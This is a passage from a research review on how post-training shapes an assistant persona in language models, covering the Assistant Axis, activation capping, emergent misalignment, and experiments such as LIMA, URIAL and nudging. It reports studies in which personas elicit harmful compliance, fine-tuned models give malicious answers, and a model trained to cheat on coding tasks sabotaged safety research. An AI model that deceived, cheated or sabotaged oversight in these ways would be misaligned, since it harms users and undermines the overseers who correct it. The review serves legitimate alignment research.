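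To check whether the pattern existed before post-training, the researchers ran the tuned Gemma's responses through its base model and found nearly identical main directions. The base model therefore distinguishes these characters in much the same way. This test does not show that the base model would play the characters itself, because the tuned model wrote the responses.

A second test used *steering*, which adds a multiple of a vector to a model's activations while it generates text. Lu and colleagues took the Assistant Axis from tuned versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, added it to the matching base models, and had them complete openings such as "My job is to". The completions described supportive professionals, such as therapists and consultants, more often and a religious purpose less often. Lu and colleagues conclude that the Assistant mainly inherits from helpful human characters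 in the base model and gains other associations, such as being an AI, during post-training.

The main direction depends on the choice of coordinates, as distances between activations do, whereas Fisher–Rao distances between outputs don't. For example, if the role vectors have a standard deviation of 3 along one coordinate and 2 along another, the first is the main direction, but doubling the scale of the second coordinate makes the second the main direction. Steering is less sensitive to this choice, because adding a vector has the same effect in any linear coordinates if the vector is converted along with the activations. A base model and its tuned version start with the same coordinates, so comparing directions between them makes more sense than comparing directions between unrelated models.

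### Drift during conversations

Lu and colleagues tested whether post-training confines a model to the Assistant by checking whether its activations stayed near the assistant end of the axis in conversations of up to 15 turns. Another AI model played the user in 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The models stayed close to their usual position when helping with coding and writing, but drifted well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. The content of the latest user message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in a model's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it moved from one turn to the next. A model's position therefore seems to depend more on what the user has just written than on where the model was before.

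Harmful answers also became more likely as Qwen drifted from the Assistant. Qwen first answered a harmless question in an assigned role, then received a harmful request. The further its first answer was from the Assistant end of the axis, the more often it complied, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. But distance along the axis doesn't identify which character has replaced the Assistant. The "angel" and "demon" roles were about equally far from the Assistant, yet the demon gave more harmful answers.

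The researchers then kept the activations within a range, a method they call *activation capping*. If v is a vector of length 1 along the axis and τ is the lowest position allowed, the rule is

h ← h + max(τ − h·v, 0) · v

For example, if τ is 2 and an activation's position is 0.5, the rule adds 1.5 along the axis. An activation already above 2 stays the same. Lu and colleagues set τ near the default assistant's average position and applied the rule at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

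The researchers tested capping on prompts that assign the model a persona likely to comply with harmful requests. Without capping, the three models gave harmful responses to these prompts 65% to 89% of the time. In Qwen and Llama, capping reduced the rate by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four tests of ability. They chose the layers and threshold using the same tests, so the benefit may be somewhat smaller on other tests. Because the rule uses a dot product, applying it in different coordinates would be a different intervention.

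This is good evidence that position along the axis affects behaviour. It also shows that a prompt can still make the model adopt other characters after post-training. Lu and colleagues write that post-training only "loosely tethers" a model to the assistant region.

### When the characters form

Checkpoints from pretraining can show how early such directions appear. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, studied four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) in Olmo 3 7B. A trait's *persona vector* is the average activation in responses showing the trait minus the average in responses showing the opposite behaviour. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so the researchers described a character called Alex and asked what Alex would do.

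Vectors extracted after only 0.22% of pretraining could steer the finished assistant toward the same traits as vectors from the end of pretraining, even though the cosine similarity between the early and late vectors was just 0.3. Post-training had therefore not replaced the early directions with unrelated ones.

In the same study, SFT weakened the effect of steering only for the impolite trait, which fits the polite tone of typical training examples. The effects of the evil and sycophantic vectors fell only after DPO, a later training stage. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suspect that an apparent increase in the evil vector's effect after SFT occurred because the trait is easier to bring out in an instruction-tuned model.

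*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) tests the order of events more directly by adding material about a desired character to the pretraining data. At the end of pretraining, a model given this material from the start scored 52.1% on a test of the intended values, compared with 49.3% for an ordinary model, a difference small enough to be chance. Most of the gap between the methods appeared only after SFT on examples tied to the persona. Pretraining can thus prepare a character that hardly affects behaviour until SFT brings it out, as the persona selection model predicts.

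### Narrow training as a test

If fine-tuning selects a character, a model trained on one unusual behaviour should also pick up the other traits of characters who behave that way. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found an example of this, which they called *emergent misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests whose answers contained security vulnerabilities. The tuned model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

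*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes how the original study measured misalignment. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. By this measure, 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions the researchers selected, and 6% were misaligned on 48 questions fixed in advance.

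In a control experiment, Betley and colleagues trained on the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user wanted it for a security course, and the broad misalignment largely disappeared. In the three-character example, suppose the professional, beginner and saboteur would write insecure code on request with probabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.8. After two such examples, their weights are 93%, 4% and 3%, almost the same as before training. The code is no longer evidence of bad character because the professional is as likely to write it as the saboteur. Marks and colleagues report a similar result for Claude, Anthropic's assistant. Training it to cheat on coding tasks also led it to sabotage safety research, but explicitly asking it to cheat during training prevented the wider change.

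Other surprising results fit the same explanation. For example, Marks and colleagues cite a model that Betley and other colleagues trained to answer like the good Terminator of the second film. When told that the year was 1984, when the first film is set, the model behaved like that film's evil Terminator.

### Persona features

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for such characters inside GPT-4o using a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns a large set of directions, called features, and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. They trained one with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations for pretraining text.

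Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. They then ran the original and tuned models on 44 test prompts and picked 1,000 features whose activity had increased strongly. They steered with each feature to find the ten that affected misalignment most. The strongest responded to quotations from morally dubious characters in pretraining text, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Several others responded to sarcasm. Adding the toxic persona feature to the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models reduced such answers.

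The feature also became more active when only 5% of the training examples contained insecure code or bad health advice, before any misaligned answers appeared in the tests. Clear misalignment required 75% bad examples for code and 25% for health. A character could therefore become stronger for some time before it often determined the model's answers.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found related features in four open models. Steering with a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. Fine-tuning on human-written documents with suitable content did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on synthetic instruction-response pairs based on the same content did. One explanation is that a document is evidence about its own author, while a response in a dialogue is evidence about the Assistant.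 Another is that the synthetic pairs were more uniform or closer to the test format.

All these models were already assistants before the narrow training began, so the experiments show that SFT can change an existing assistant's character. It is harder to show that SFT originally selected the Assistant from among a base model's characters.

### Rival explanations

What Nadaf calls the accumulation account might explain the same results without inference about a character. Training on the narrow task changes weights that other behaviour also uses, and broad misalignment is a by-product. This is close to the spillover theory described earlier. The prompt control does not rule out this account, because changing the request also changes the gradients.

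Nadaf tested the accounts on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The model read identical responses after two different system prompts, one describing a reckless speaker and the other a careful one. Since the words were the same, the difference in activations reflected who the speaker was supposed to be. Nadaf extracted the main directions of this difference before any narrow training and then intervened on them:

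| Intervention | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training on bad advice | 27.7% |
| Removing the persona directions from the activations during training | 0.0% |
| Removing the same number of random directions | 27.5% |
| Adding the persona directions to the original model, without training | Up to 45.4% |

These results support an explanation based on existing persona directions, but removing those directions also stopped the model from learning to give the bad advice, and the share of its answers that followed the narrow training fell from 90% to zero. The experiment therefore does not show whether removing the directions prevents broad misalignment specifically or stops the model from learning any bad behaviour. Nadaf extracted the directions from a tuned assistant, so they may not have come from pretraining.

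Nadaf's version of the prompt control also failed to reproduce the original result in the judged answers. The share of misaligned answers was 1.8% to 5.2% after training on insecure code, and 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the same code with an educational purpose. However, the first gradient step pushed slightly harder toward misaligned answers when the code had no educational purpose. The model was probably smaller than GPT-4o and the rates were low, but the result weakens the control as general evidence for character selection.

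A different explanation relies on similarity between prompts. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) criticises persona-based accounts for depending on subjective manipulations of activations, and instead studies how similar the model's representations are. It also cites Soligo and colleagues, who argue that broad misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment limited to one task. If so, training might generalise broadly because the broad change is the simpler way to fit the examples.

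There is some evidence that similarity plays a role. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that activations on the test prompts before narrow training could predict the models' alignment scores on those prompts afterwards. This worked with activations from either the base model or the instruction-tuned one. However, a network might represent two prompts similarly because the same kind of character would answer both in a certain way, so similarity and character selection could describe the same mechanism.

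The persona selection model also puts few limits on the probabilities one can assume. If the careless beginner in the earlier example adds unrequested flaws with probability 0.40 instead of 0.10, then after two examples the beginner has 70% of the weight and the saboteur 30%, and the theory would mainly predict incompetence. A stronger test would first estimate these probabilities from the base model, then use them to predict the effects of narrow training.

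The observed rates are also a problem for a literal Bayesian reading, which explains the direction of the change better than its size. If every example were independent evidence, thousands of them would make one character practically certain, yet only 6% of GPT-4o's answers on the larger set of questions were misaligned. Perhaps the selected character is only occasionally malicious, questions unrelated to code bring back the old Assistant, or gradient descent moved the weights only part of the way.

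### Is the Assistant one character among many?

The account also assumes that the Assistant is the same kind of thing as the other characters. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, tested this in the tuned version of Gemma 3 4B. They compared sparse autoencoder features in three settings: default answers, answers in an assigned role, and stories with characters. The roles were a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog. After filtering out features that did not distinguish the settings, they counted how many each pair shared:

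| Layer | Default and role-play | Default and story |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 30 | 1 |
| Middle | 44 | 7 |
| Late | 24 | 4 |

Amplifying a few of the features made the model behave more like the Assistant. At the middle and late layers, these features were active during role-play but not in stories. There were few of them, only two at the late layer, but they suggest that a tuned model told to be a janitor represents something like the Assistant playing a janitor. Lu and colleagues obtained their role vectors for the Assistant Axis by giving tuned models system prompts, so those vectors may also represent roles the Assistant can play more than characters in the base model.

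If post-training only selected a character, the Assistant's preferences should affect only its own turns. Marks and colleagues tested this with a message in which a user tosses a coin to choose between a harmless task and a harmful one, cutting the message off just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued one such message with the result for the harmless task 88% of the time and for the harmful task 1% of the time. Its base model typically gave each outcome a probability of about 50% across many versions of the prompt. The Assistant's preference had affected the model's predictions of what a user would write.

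*Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (Nguyen, 2026) repeated the test on open models with 400 prompts, balancing the order of the tasks and which one was assigned to heads. Tuned models generally favoured the harmless outcome, but the effect varied widely. The harmless outcome had a probability of 83% in Qwen 2.5 14B and only 54% in Llama 3.1 8B. In Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct, the preference was absent in the base model and after SFT, and appeared only with DPO. In a related reasoning model, it did not appear at any stage. In these pipelines, SFT left the prediction of users neutral, as would be expected from selection, and the clearest departure came from later training.

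Narrow SFT can still change an existing preference. Training Llama 3.1 8B to give reckless advice about sport or finance lowered the probability of the harmless outcome to 42–43%, although the training covered only the Assistant's turns. Nguyen's results could mean either that a character's traits leak into other speakers or that the network has acquired preferences of its own.

Marks and colleagues also concede that post-training creates some things that no character in the base model could have had. For example, a base model has not learned the special syntax that Claude uses to call software tools. On their account, the network learns that the Assistant knows this syntax, but it could not get the syntax just by selecting an existing character. They also cite studies that found features specific to tuned models, often for refusals or chat-template tokens. In one study, these made up less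 than 1% of all features, but that count may understate their effect because a single refusal feature can change the answer to every harmful request.

The search for features may also favour those inherited from pretraining. Marks and colleagues warn that these may be easier to interpret than new ones, in which case researchers would find mostly inherited features even if many new ones existed. The autoencoder that Wang and colleagues used has a related bias, because it learned its dictionary from pretraining text and so could not learn features that appear only after fine-tuning. They expected this to matter little in a brief training run, but suggest that longer runs may need *crosscoders*, which learn a single dictionary from the activations of the pretrained and fine-tuned models.

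## Experiments that produce an assistant with little or no training

If a base model already assigns appreciable probability to assistant-like answers, a small intervention should be enough to turn it into an assistant. Researchers have tested this with interventions that contain far too little information to teach a model how to answer questions in general. They have trained the model on a thousand examples, put three examples in its prompt, let a small assistant model supply one word in ten, and trained it on answers without the questions. Anything the model can do afterwards that the intervention did not contain must come from pretraining. These experiments test whether an ability was already present, not how far the output distribution moves.

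### LIMA: a thousand examples

Zhou and colleagues took 400 of LIMA's 1,000 training examples from Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for creative writing and 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. They wrote the other 200 themselves in the tone of a helpful assistant. Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers with those of other systems on 300 prompts and judged LIMA's equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Anthropic's Claude, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with reinforcement learning. These were the versions available in April 2023. LIMA also did better than a copy of the same base model tuned on 52,000 examples.

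When Zhou and colleagues tuned a smaller LLaMA model on up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange answers, ChatGPT's ratings of its responses stayed about the same. Using unfiltered answers instead of carefully chosen ones lowered the rating by half a point on a six-point scale.

LIMA's 1,000 training examples were all single exchanges, and the model failed on 15 of 42 turns in live conversations. After the researchers added 30 dialogues and trained again from the base model, it failed on 1 of 46. Thirty dialogues are hardly enough to teach conversation from scratch, so this result supports the idea that the base model already had the ability, although the test covered only ten conversations.

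The main comparison did not include the untuned LLaMA model, so it cannot show how much the 1,000 examples added. The percentages count ties as successes, and raters chose the answer they preferred, which was not necessarily the correct one.

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, showed how much this last point matters. They tuned the Llama-3-8B base model either on LIMA's data or on 1,000 examples of the task they were testing. They then measured accuracy and had GPT-4o, using LIMA's own judging prompt, choose between the two models' answers:

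| Test | Accuracy, LIMA data | Accuracy, task data | Judge preferred LIMA version | Judge preferred task version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | 14.7% | 46.5% | 84.4% | 0.24% |
| Questions that need two facts | 21% | 36% | 20% | 57% |

On mathematics, the judge nearly always preferred the model that was usually wrong. Most of the evidence for assistants made with little or no training comes from judge models like this one, so it is better evidence of how well answers are written than of whether they are correct.

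### URIAL: three examples in a prompt

After their token-rank analysis, Lin and colleagues tried to get an assistant from a base model without changing its weights. Their method, URIAL, places the same 1,011 tokens before every question. This text describes a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, then gives three example questions with answers. Each answer starts by engaging with the question, and most set out numbered points and end with a short summary. One answer responds to a request for ways to torture a friend who stole money by explaining the ethical problem and suggesting something better.

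GPT-4 and ChatGPT rated responses to 1,000 prompts on a scale of 1 to 5 for qualities such as helpfulness, clarity and safety. Llama-2-7B scored 2.90 with a bare question-and-answer template, 3.18 with a few plainly written examples and 4.33 with URIAL. Its official chat version scored 4.47. With two stronger base models, URIAL scored higher than the official tuned versions, by 4.63 to 4.44 for Mistral-7B, whose tuned version had only SFT, and by 4.74 to 4.67 for Llama-2-70B.

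The later record is less favourable. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tested URIAL on more models with MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 scores from 1 to 10:

| Model | URIAL, first turn | Official assistant, first turn | URIAL, second turn | Official assistant, second turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
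| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.84 | 8.29 | 4.65 | 7.42 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL beat the official assistant only on the first turn, and only for the two models that had done well in the original study. Part of the second-turn gap arises because the prompt contains no follow-up questions. Extending its three examples to two turns raised Llama-3.1-8B's second-turn score from 5.31 to 6.44, still below the official assistant's 7.73. The gaps may be wider for newer models because longer post-training added abilities, or because the prompt suits those models less well.

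Zhao and colleagues also found that URIAL's success owed a lot to decoding settings that Lin and colleagues had not discussed. URIAL's program lowered the scores of tokens that had already appeared, then always took the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. With these settings and no examples, the Mistral-7B v0.2 base model scored 6.61 on the first turn, compared with 7.00 with URIAL. When the program sampled at higher temperatures, the base model's score depended heavily on the settings, while the official assistant's barely changed. For this model, then, the most probable continuation was often a reasonable answer, but a lot of the remaining probability lay on worse text. Tuning removed much of the probability on worse text, but this change doesn't show under greedy decoding.

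Zhao and colleagues compared prompting and SFT using the same examples. On Mistral-7B, the two gave nearly identical first-turn scores with 3 to 50 examples, and only SFT kept improving after that. On Llama-3.1-8B, prompting was better with up to 30 examples, and SFT needed 2,000 to 4,000 to match it. With so few examples, changing the weights has about the same effect as putting the examples in the prompt. Second-turn answers, however, got worse with more examples in the prompt and better with more SFT, even though all the examples were single exchanges. SFT had apparently strengthened something more general than the format of the examples.

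### Nudging: a few words from a smaller assistant

*NUDGING* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) introduced the method that Yang and colleagues later used to study the branching factor. A large base model writes the response, and a small tuned model supplies a word whenever the base model's top probability falls below a threshold, usually 0.3 or 0.4. The small model also determines when the response ends.

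The method depends on base models being uncertain where tuning changes the token, which they tend to be, and on small and large assistants agreeing on what to write there, which they often do. In one analysis, the base model gave its top token a probability below 0.5 at only 11% of positions, but these included over 80% of the tokens that tuning changed. The inserted words made up about a tenth of the text in most tests, and most of them were markers such as "Great", "Here" or "1."

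The table gives average accuracy on 11 tests of reasoning and knowledge:

| Base model and small assistant | Base model alone | Small assistant alone | Combined | Large assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 70B and 7B | 33.8% | 42.5% | 57.9% | 56.7% |
| Gemma-2, 27B and 2B | 12.4% | 55.7% | 70.3% | 74.4% |
| OLMo, 7B and 1B | 28.9% | 31.3% | 40.8% | 39.2% |

On a test that involves joining the last letters of several words, the Gemma-2 base model scored 6.7% and the small assistant 4.7%. Together they scored 86.0%, compared with 82.0% for the large assistant. Replacing the small assistant with a larger one improved results little, whereas using a larger base model improved them a lot. Both results suggest that the skill was in the base model and that the small assistant mainly prompted the base model to use it.

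The base models' own scores exaggerate the effect, because they reflect how often a base model responds to a bare instruction as well as what it knows. Gemma-2's 12.4% therefore does not measure its reasoning. The helper may also supply content, since a model can be uncertain because the problem is hard. A comparison across model families makes this less likely to explain most of the gain. The Gemma-2 base model solved 65.3% of the grade-school problems with words from Llama-2-7B-chat, which solved 25.5% alone.

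On the grade-school problems, the combined Gemma-2 models scored 74.6%, still below the large assistant's 85.4%. Fei and colleagues note that developers now use post-training to improve mathematics and coding, and they leave open how nudging would fit with that. They also ran URIAL on the same 11 tests. It averaged about 10 points less than nudging for Llama-2 and Gemma-2, and 25 points less for OLMo, where the prompt made the model refuse harmless questions. On open-ended requests, URIAL did as well as nudging or slightly better. A single fixed prompt therefore seems to set an assistant's manner well but adapt poorly to specific tasks.

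### Training on answers without questions

Hewitt and colleagues, in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, removed the part of SFT that seems most necessary. They trained on the answers in a slightly extended version of LIMA but replaced every question with an empty string. The loss for each example was

−log p_θ(response | empty string)

Such training can make assistant-like text more probable in general, but it contains no information about which answer belongs to which question. A judge model then compared the result with a copy of the same base model given ordinary SFT on the full pairs, adjusting for length. At 50%, the two would be equally good. The researchers ran the same comparison for models tuned on a single narrow task:

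| Training data | Win rate, Llama-2-7B | Win rate, OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Answers only | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| 1,000 mathematics word problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| 571 poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| 1,000 recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| 374 requests for Python code | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| 1,000 chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

The answers-only models performed close to those trained with ordinary SFT. A few answers begin by restating their question, which could have taught the models to connect answers with questions, but the result for OLMo hardly changed when the researchers removed such openings. *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) describes a similar method that also leaves out the marker for the user's turn, and likewise reports that the tuned models could use instructions. Answers without questions can also work in a prompt. When Zhao and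 colleagues deleted the questions from URIAL's three examples and kept the answers, first-turn scores fell by about 0.1 or less. Both of their models did worse with only the questions than with no examples.

Hewitt and colleagues suggest that a base model already ranks answers correctly but ranks other kinds of text above all of them. They tested whether a model, given an instruction, assigns a higher probability to the response written for that instruction than to one written for another. The Llama-2-7B base model did so for 80.4% of pairs and its instruction-tuned version for 77.4%. For OLMo, the figures were 74.5% and 74.3%. Tuning did not improve these scores, which are far from perfect, perhaps because raw probabilities favour shorter responses.

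An invented example shows why training on answers without questions would be enough. Suppose that, when given a question, a base model assigns 1.5% of its probability to good answers, 0.1% to answers that belong to other questions, and 98.4% to everything else. Training without questions then makes every assistant-like answer 1,000 times as probable relative to everything else. After rescaling, good answers have 88% of the probability, misplaced answers 6%, and everything else 6%. Good answers are still 15 times as probable as misplaced ones, as they were in the base model, because the training raised both by the same factor. This is close to pure selection, where the selected region is assistant-like answers in general.

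The single-task results are harder to reconcile with the idea that SFT selects the region of the pretrained distribution its examples come from. A model trained only on poems explained how the US states got their names, although that idea predicts it would write a poem. The model trained on word problems used the dataset's format for similar problems, but on other prompts the only obvious trace of training was a tendency to end answers with four hash signs and a number. Training had shifted these models toward responding, but the prompt still determined the kind of response.

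The exception was the models trained on chess, which answered almost every prompt with a chess game. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this is because nearly all chess games begin in the same few ways. That would fit the earlier account of the gradient. When every example starts with the same token, training can fit the examples by making that token more likely after any prompt, and a chess game follows once the token appears.

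Hewitt and colleagues then dispensed with training altogether. They multiplied the base model's next-token probabilities by those of a tiny hand-written model and rescaled:

p(w | text so far) = p_base(w | text so far) · p_rules(w | text so far) / Z

Here Z makes the probabilities sum to one. The hand-written model's three rules steadily raise the probability of ending the response, penalise any token that has already appeared, and change the probabilities of 15 words by fixed amounts. For example, the last rule makes "I" and "should" less likely, because the base model used such words to begin mistaken refusals. With all three rules, Llama-2-7B won 24.4% of comparisons. Removing any one rule cut the rate to between 10% and 16%.

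Adjusting the probabilities of fifteen words cannot teach a model to answer questions, so the base model must already have had that ability. But the adjusted model won only 24.4% of comparisons, well short of parity, against a small model tuned on about 1,000 examples. Some of its published answers were coherent but not useful.

A base model's ability to follow instructions may also not come from ordinary text, because developers increasingly include instructions and responses in pretraining data. Hewitt and colleagues could not rule this out for Llama-2, but they found similar results for OLMo, whose developers had not deliberately included any such data. In many newer base models, part of what SFT appears to uncover may come from examples that developers deliberately added to the pretraining data.

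### The shortest program that does the task

Examples, prompts and rules are hard to compare with one another. The program-length measure that Vergara-Browne and colleagues proposed puts them on one scale. For a task T, a target score δ and a model's weights θ, the task's complexity is

C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T when it can use θ

The program's length includes its code and any prompt, training examples or extra weights it carries, but not the model or standard software libraries. Programs store text compressed using the model, so a passage to which the model gives probability p takes about −log₂ p bits. A prompt to which the model gives high probability therefore adds little to the length.

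No procedure can find the shortest program in general, so the researchers built many programs and kept the best. The programs used prompts, retrained the model on stored examples or added low-rank adapters. Prompts gave the best results at the shortest lengths, stored examples at medium lengths and adapters at the longest. Every figure is an upper limit on the length of the shortest program, because someone might find a shorter one.

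The study covered three models (SmolLM3 3B, Olmo 3 7B and Olmo 3 32B) and three tasks: grade-school mathematics, English-to-French translation, and following formatting instructions that can be checked automatically. Before adaptation, the models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised Olmo 3 32B's score to 72.2%, and one of about 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%. In translation, a program of 3,992 bits raised Olmo 3 7B's score on a standard 100-point scale from 22.6 to 34.4. A program of about 500 bytes is too small to teach arithmetic or French to a model that lacks them, so the pretrained models must already have had these abilities.

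The study's second finding is less comfortable for the superficial alignment hypothesis. Getting the best performance out of pretrained weights took much longer programs:

| Model and task | Best score from pretrained weights | Program length at that score |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B, mathematics | 58.4% | 6.2 gigabytes |
| Olmo 3 7B, mathematics | 67.6% | 625 kilobytes |
| Olmo 3 7B, format instructions | 68.5% | 3.1 megabytes |

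After post-training, making programs longer than about a kilobyte improved performance almost no further. Post-training had cut the program length needed for the same performance by several orders of magnitude, in effect by storing in the weights information that a user of the pretrained model would have to supply.

The 6.2-gigabyte program probably contains a complete tuned copy of the model, since three billion weights at 16 bits each take up about 6 gigabytes. Vergara-Browne and colleagues report that their largest dataset is about 4 megabytes. If the copy came from training on that data, a program that stored the data and repeated the training could be over a thousand times shorter. The Olmo 3 figures are therefore safer evidence that full performance takes more than a prompt.

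Post-training also raised SmolLM3's mathematics score from 58.4% to 82.8%, which none of the programs reached using its pretrained weights. Some of this gain could come from preparation for these specific tests, because the post-training data for SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 included training examples for both the mathematics and the format tests. Olmo 3's post-training also included methods other than SFT, so these results do not isolate the effect of SFT.

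### Accuracy that keeps rising with more data

Raghavendra and colleagues made the main objection to the superficial alignment hypothesis. If SFT only teaches a format, performance should level off after a few examples. They tuned Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral base models with SFT alone, using up to 10,000 examples for mathematics, coding, instruction following or questions that need several facts. Accuracy P grew with the number of examples D roughly as a power law:

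P ∝ D^(1/b)

If b = 4, for example, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by about 1.8. This relationship held over the tested range, though it cannot continue indefinitely because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. The models showed a similar trend on newly written mathematics problems, so memorised test answers do not explain it.

The researchers then had GPT-4o classify the mistakes of Llama-3 models at four stages of tuning. Formatting errors had mostly gone after 100 examples, while reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling up to the full dataset of 7,500. This explains how LIMA's ratings could stay flat while accuracy elsewhere kept rising, since a judge who looks mainly at style would see little improvement after the first 100 examples.

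Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the hypothesis doesn't require a model to reach the highest possible score. Perfecting some tasks may take any amount of information, but a few hundred bytes still get a strong model most of the way. That is fair, but it turns the hypothesis into a claim about how much performance a model can gain from little information, and Raghavendra and colleagues are still right about the rest of the improvement.

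Accuracy can also rise without any new ability. Suppose a model gets each step of a five-step problem right 85% of the time, so it solves 44% of such problems. If tuning raises the rate per step to 95%, it solves 77%, even though every correct step was already by far its most likely choice. Counting errors cannot distinguish this from learning a new method. A better test would be to sample many solutions from the base model, using a good prompt, and check whether any are correct for the problems that only the tuned model solves.

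### What a new output layer can recover

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to separate the two kinds of change inside the network. A language model's last step multiplies the final activation by a matrix W to get a score for each token. The researchers kept the rest of the Llama-2 base model fixed and trained only an addition to this matrix:

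scores = (W + ΔW) · f_base(text so far)

ΔW was chosen to minimise the KL divergence from Llama-2-chat's next-token distribution to the modified model's. The modified model can change the style of its output, but at each position it can use only what the base model's layers have computed. The table compares this method with others. The harm score measures responses to harmful requests, and lower is better.

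| Llama-2 version | Mathematics, 7B | Mathematics, 13B | True and informative answers, 7B | True and informative answers, 13B | Harm score, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.7% | 6.6% | 34% | 23% | 3.84 |
| URIAL prompt | 4.9% | 17.7% | 41% | 50% | 1.29 |
| SFT on LIMA's data | 5.8% | 11.4% | 42% | 51% | 4.63 |
| New output layer | 14.0% | 22.6% | 66% | 55% | 1.00 |
| Official chat model | 23.0% | 32.4% | 68% | 71% | 1.00 |

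The new output layer recovered all of the improvement in safety, but on average only 58% of the improvement in mathematics and 78% of that in truthfulness. It reduced the divergence from the chat model to nearly zero over roughly the first ten tokens, but more divergence remained in later tokens. In one example, matching the chat model's style was not enough to produce the right answer. The modified model set out a bakery bill as the chat model did and calculated the three items correctly, but it added $204, $160 and $330 to get $894, while the chat model got the correct total of $694.

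Chen and colleagues conclude that alignment is more than superficial. Their definition counts knowledge as superficial only if a linear layer can read it out, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues object that there is no obvious reason for this restriction. When Vergara-Browne and colleagues trained only the output layer of Olmo 3 7B for mathematics, the programs were neither short nor accurate. A short prompt also changes what the middle layers compute, without changing any weights. The gap therefore shows that tuning altered the computation, but not whether the base model could already have performed that computation in another context. The chat models had also been through reinforcement learning, so SFT may be responsible for only part of the gap.

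### Which abilities look selected and which look built

The evidence that fine-tuning selects behaviors the pretrained model already has is strongest for answering at all, using an assistant's tone and layout, and matching an answer to its question. Three hand-written rules or a prompt can bring out these behaviors, and models ranked responses no better after tuning than before. Holding a conversation probably belongs in the same group, because training on 30 dialogues improved it so much.

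Refusing harmful requests also seems to be selected from the pretrained distribution, since changing the output layer was enough to produce it. But a training set can select helpful answers without selecting refusals. SFT on LIMA's data, which contains only 13 examples of full or partial refusal, made Llama-2-7B's responses to harmful requests worse than the base model's, presumably because the model had become more willing to answer anything. In the original study, the much larger LIMA model responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent.

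Mathematical performance seems to come partly from the base model and partly from fine-tuning. A prompt of a few hundred bytes or some inserted words can elicit most of a strong base model's ability, but SFT on solved problems raises accuracy beyond what methods that use little or no training reach. It is unsettled how much of this further gain is new skill and how much is greater reliability.

New facts are the clearest case of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adding to a model rather than selecting from what it already learned. Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events from after Llama-3-8B's training data ended. They fine-tuned the base model on a description of each event, then asked it questions that needed one further step, such as who the father of 2023's most-streamed artist on Spotify is. SFT had to supply the artist's name, but the father's name could come from pretraining.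 Accuracy rose from 12% to 37%. For a copy first trained on multi-step questions about older facts, it rose from 27% to 55%.

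## Experiments on forgetting and reversal: what happens to the rest of the distribution

Assistant answers are a small part of what a base model can write, and no term in the SFT loss preserves the rest. In the two-mode mixture model, SFT run to its optimum removes the old mode. In real networks, researchers measure the effect by fine-tuning a model on one task and testing it on unrelated ones. They call a drop in scores on the unrelated tasks *forgetting*, although the drop alone does not show whether an ability is gone or only harder to bring out.

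### KL divergence as a predictor of forgetting

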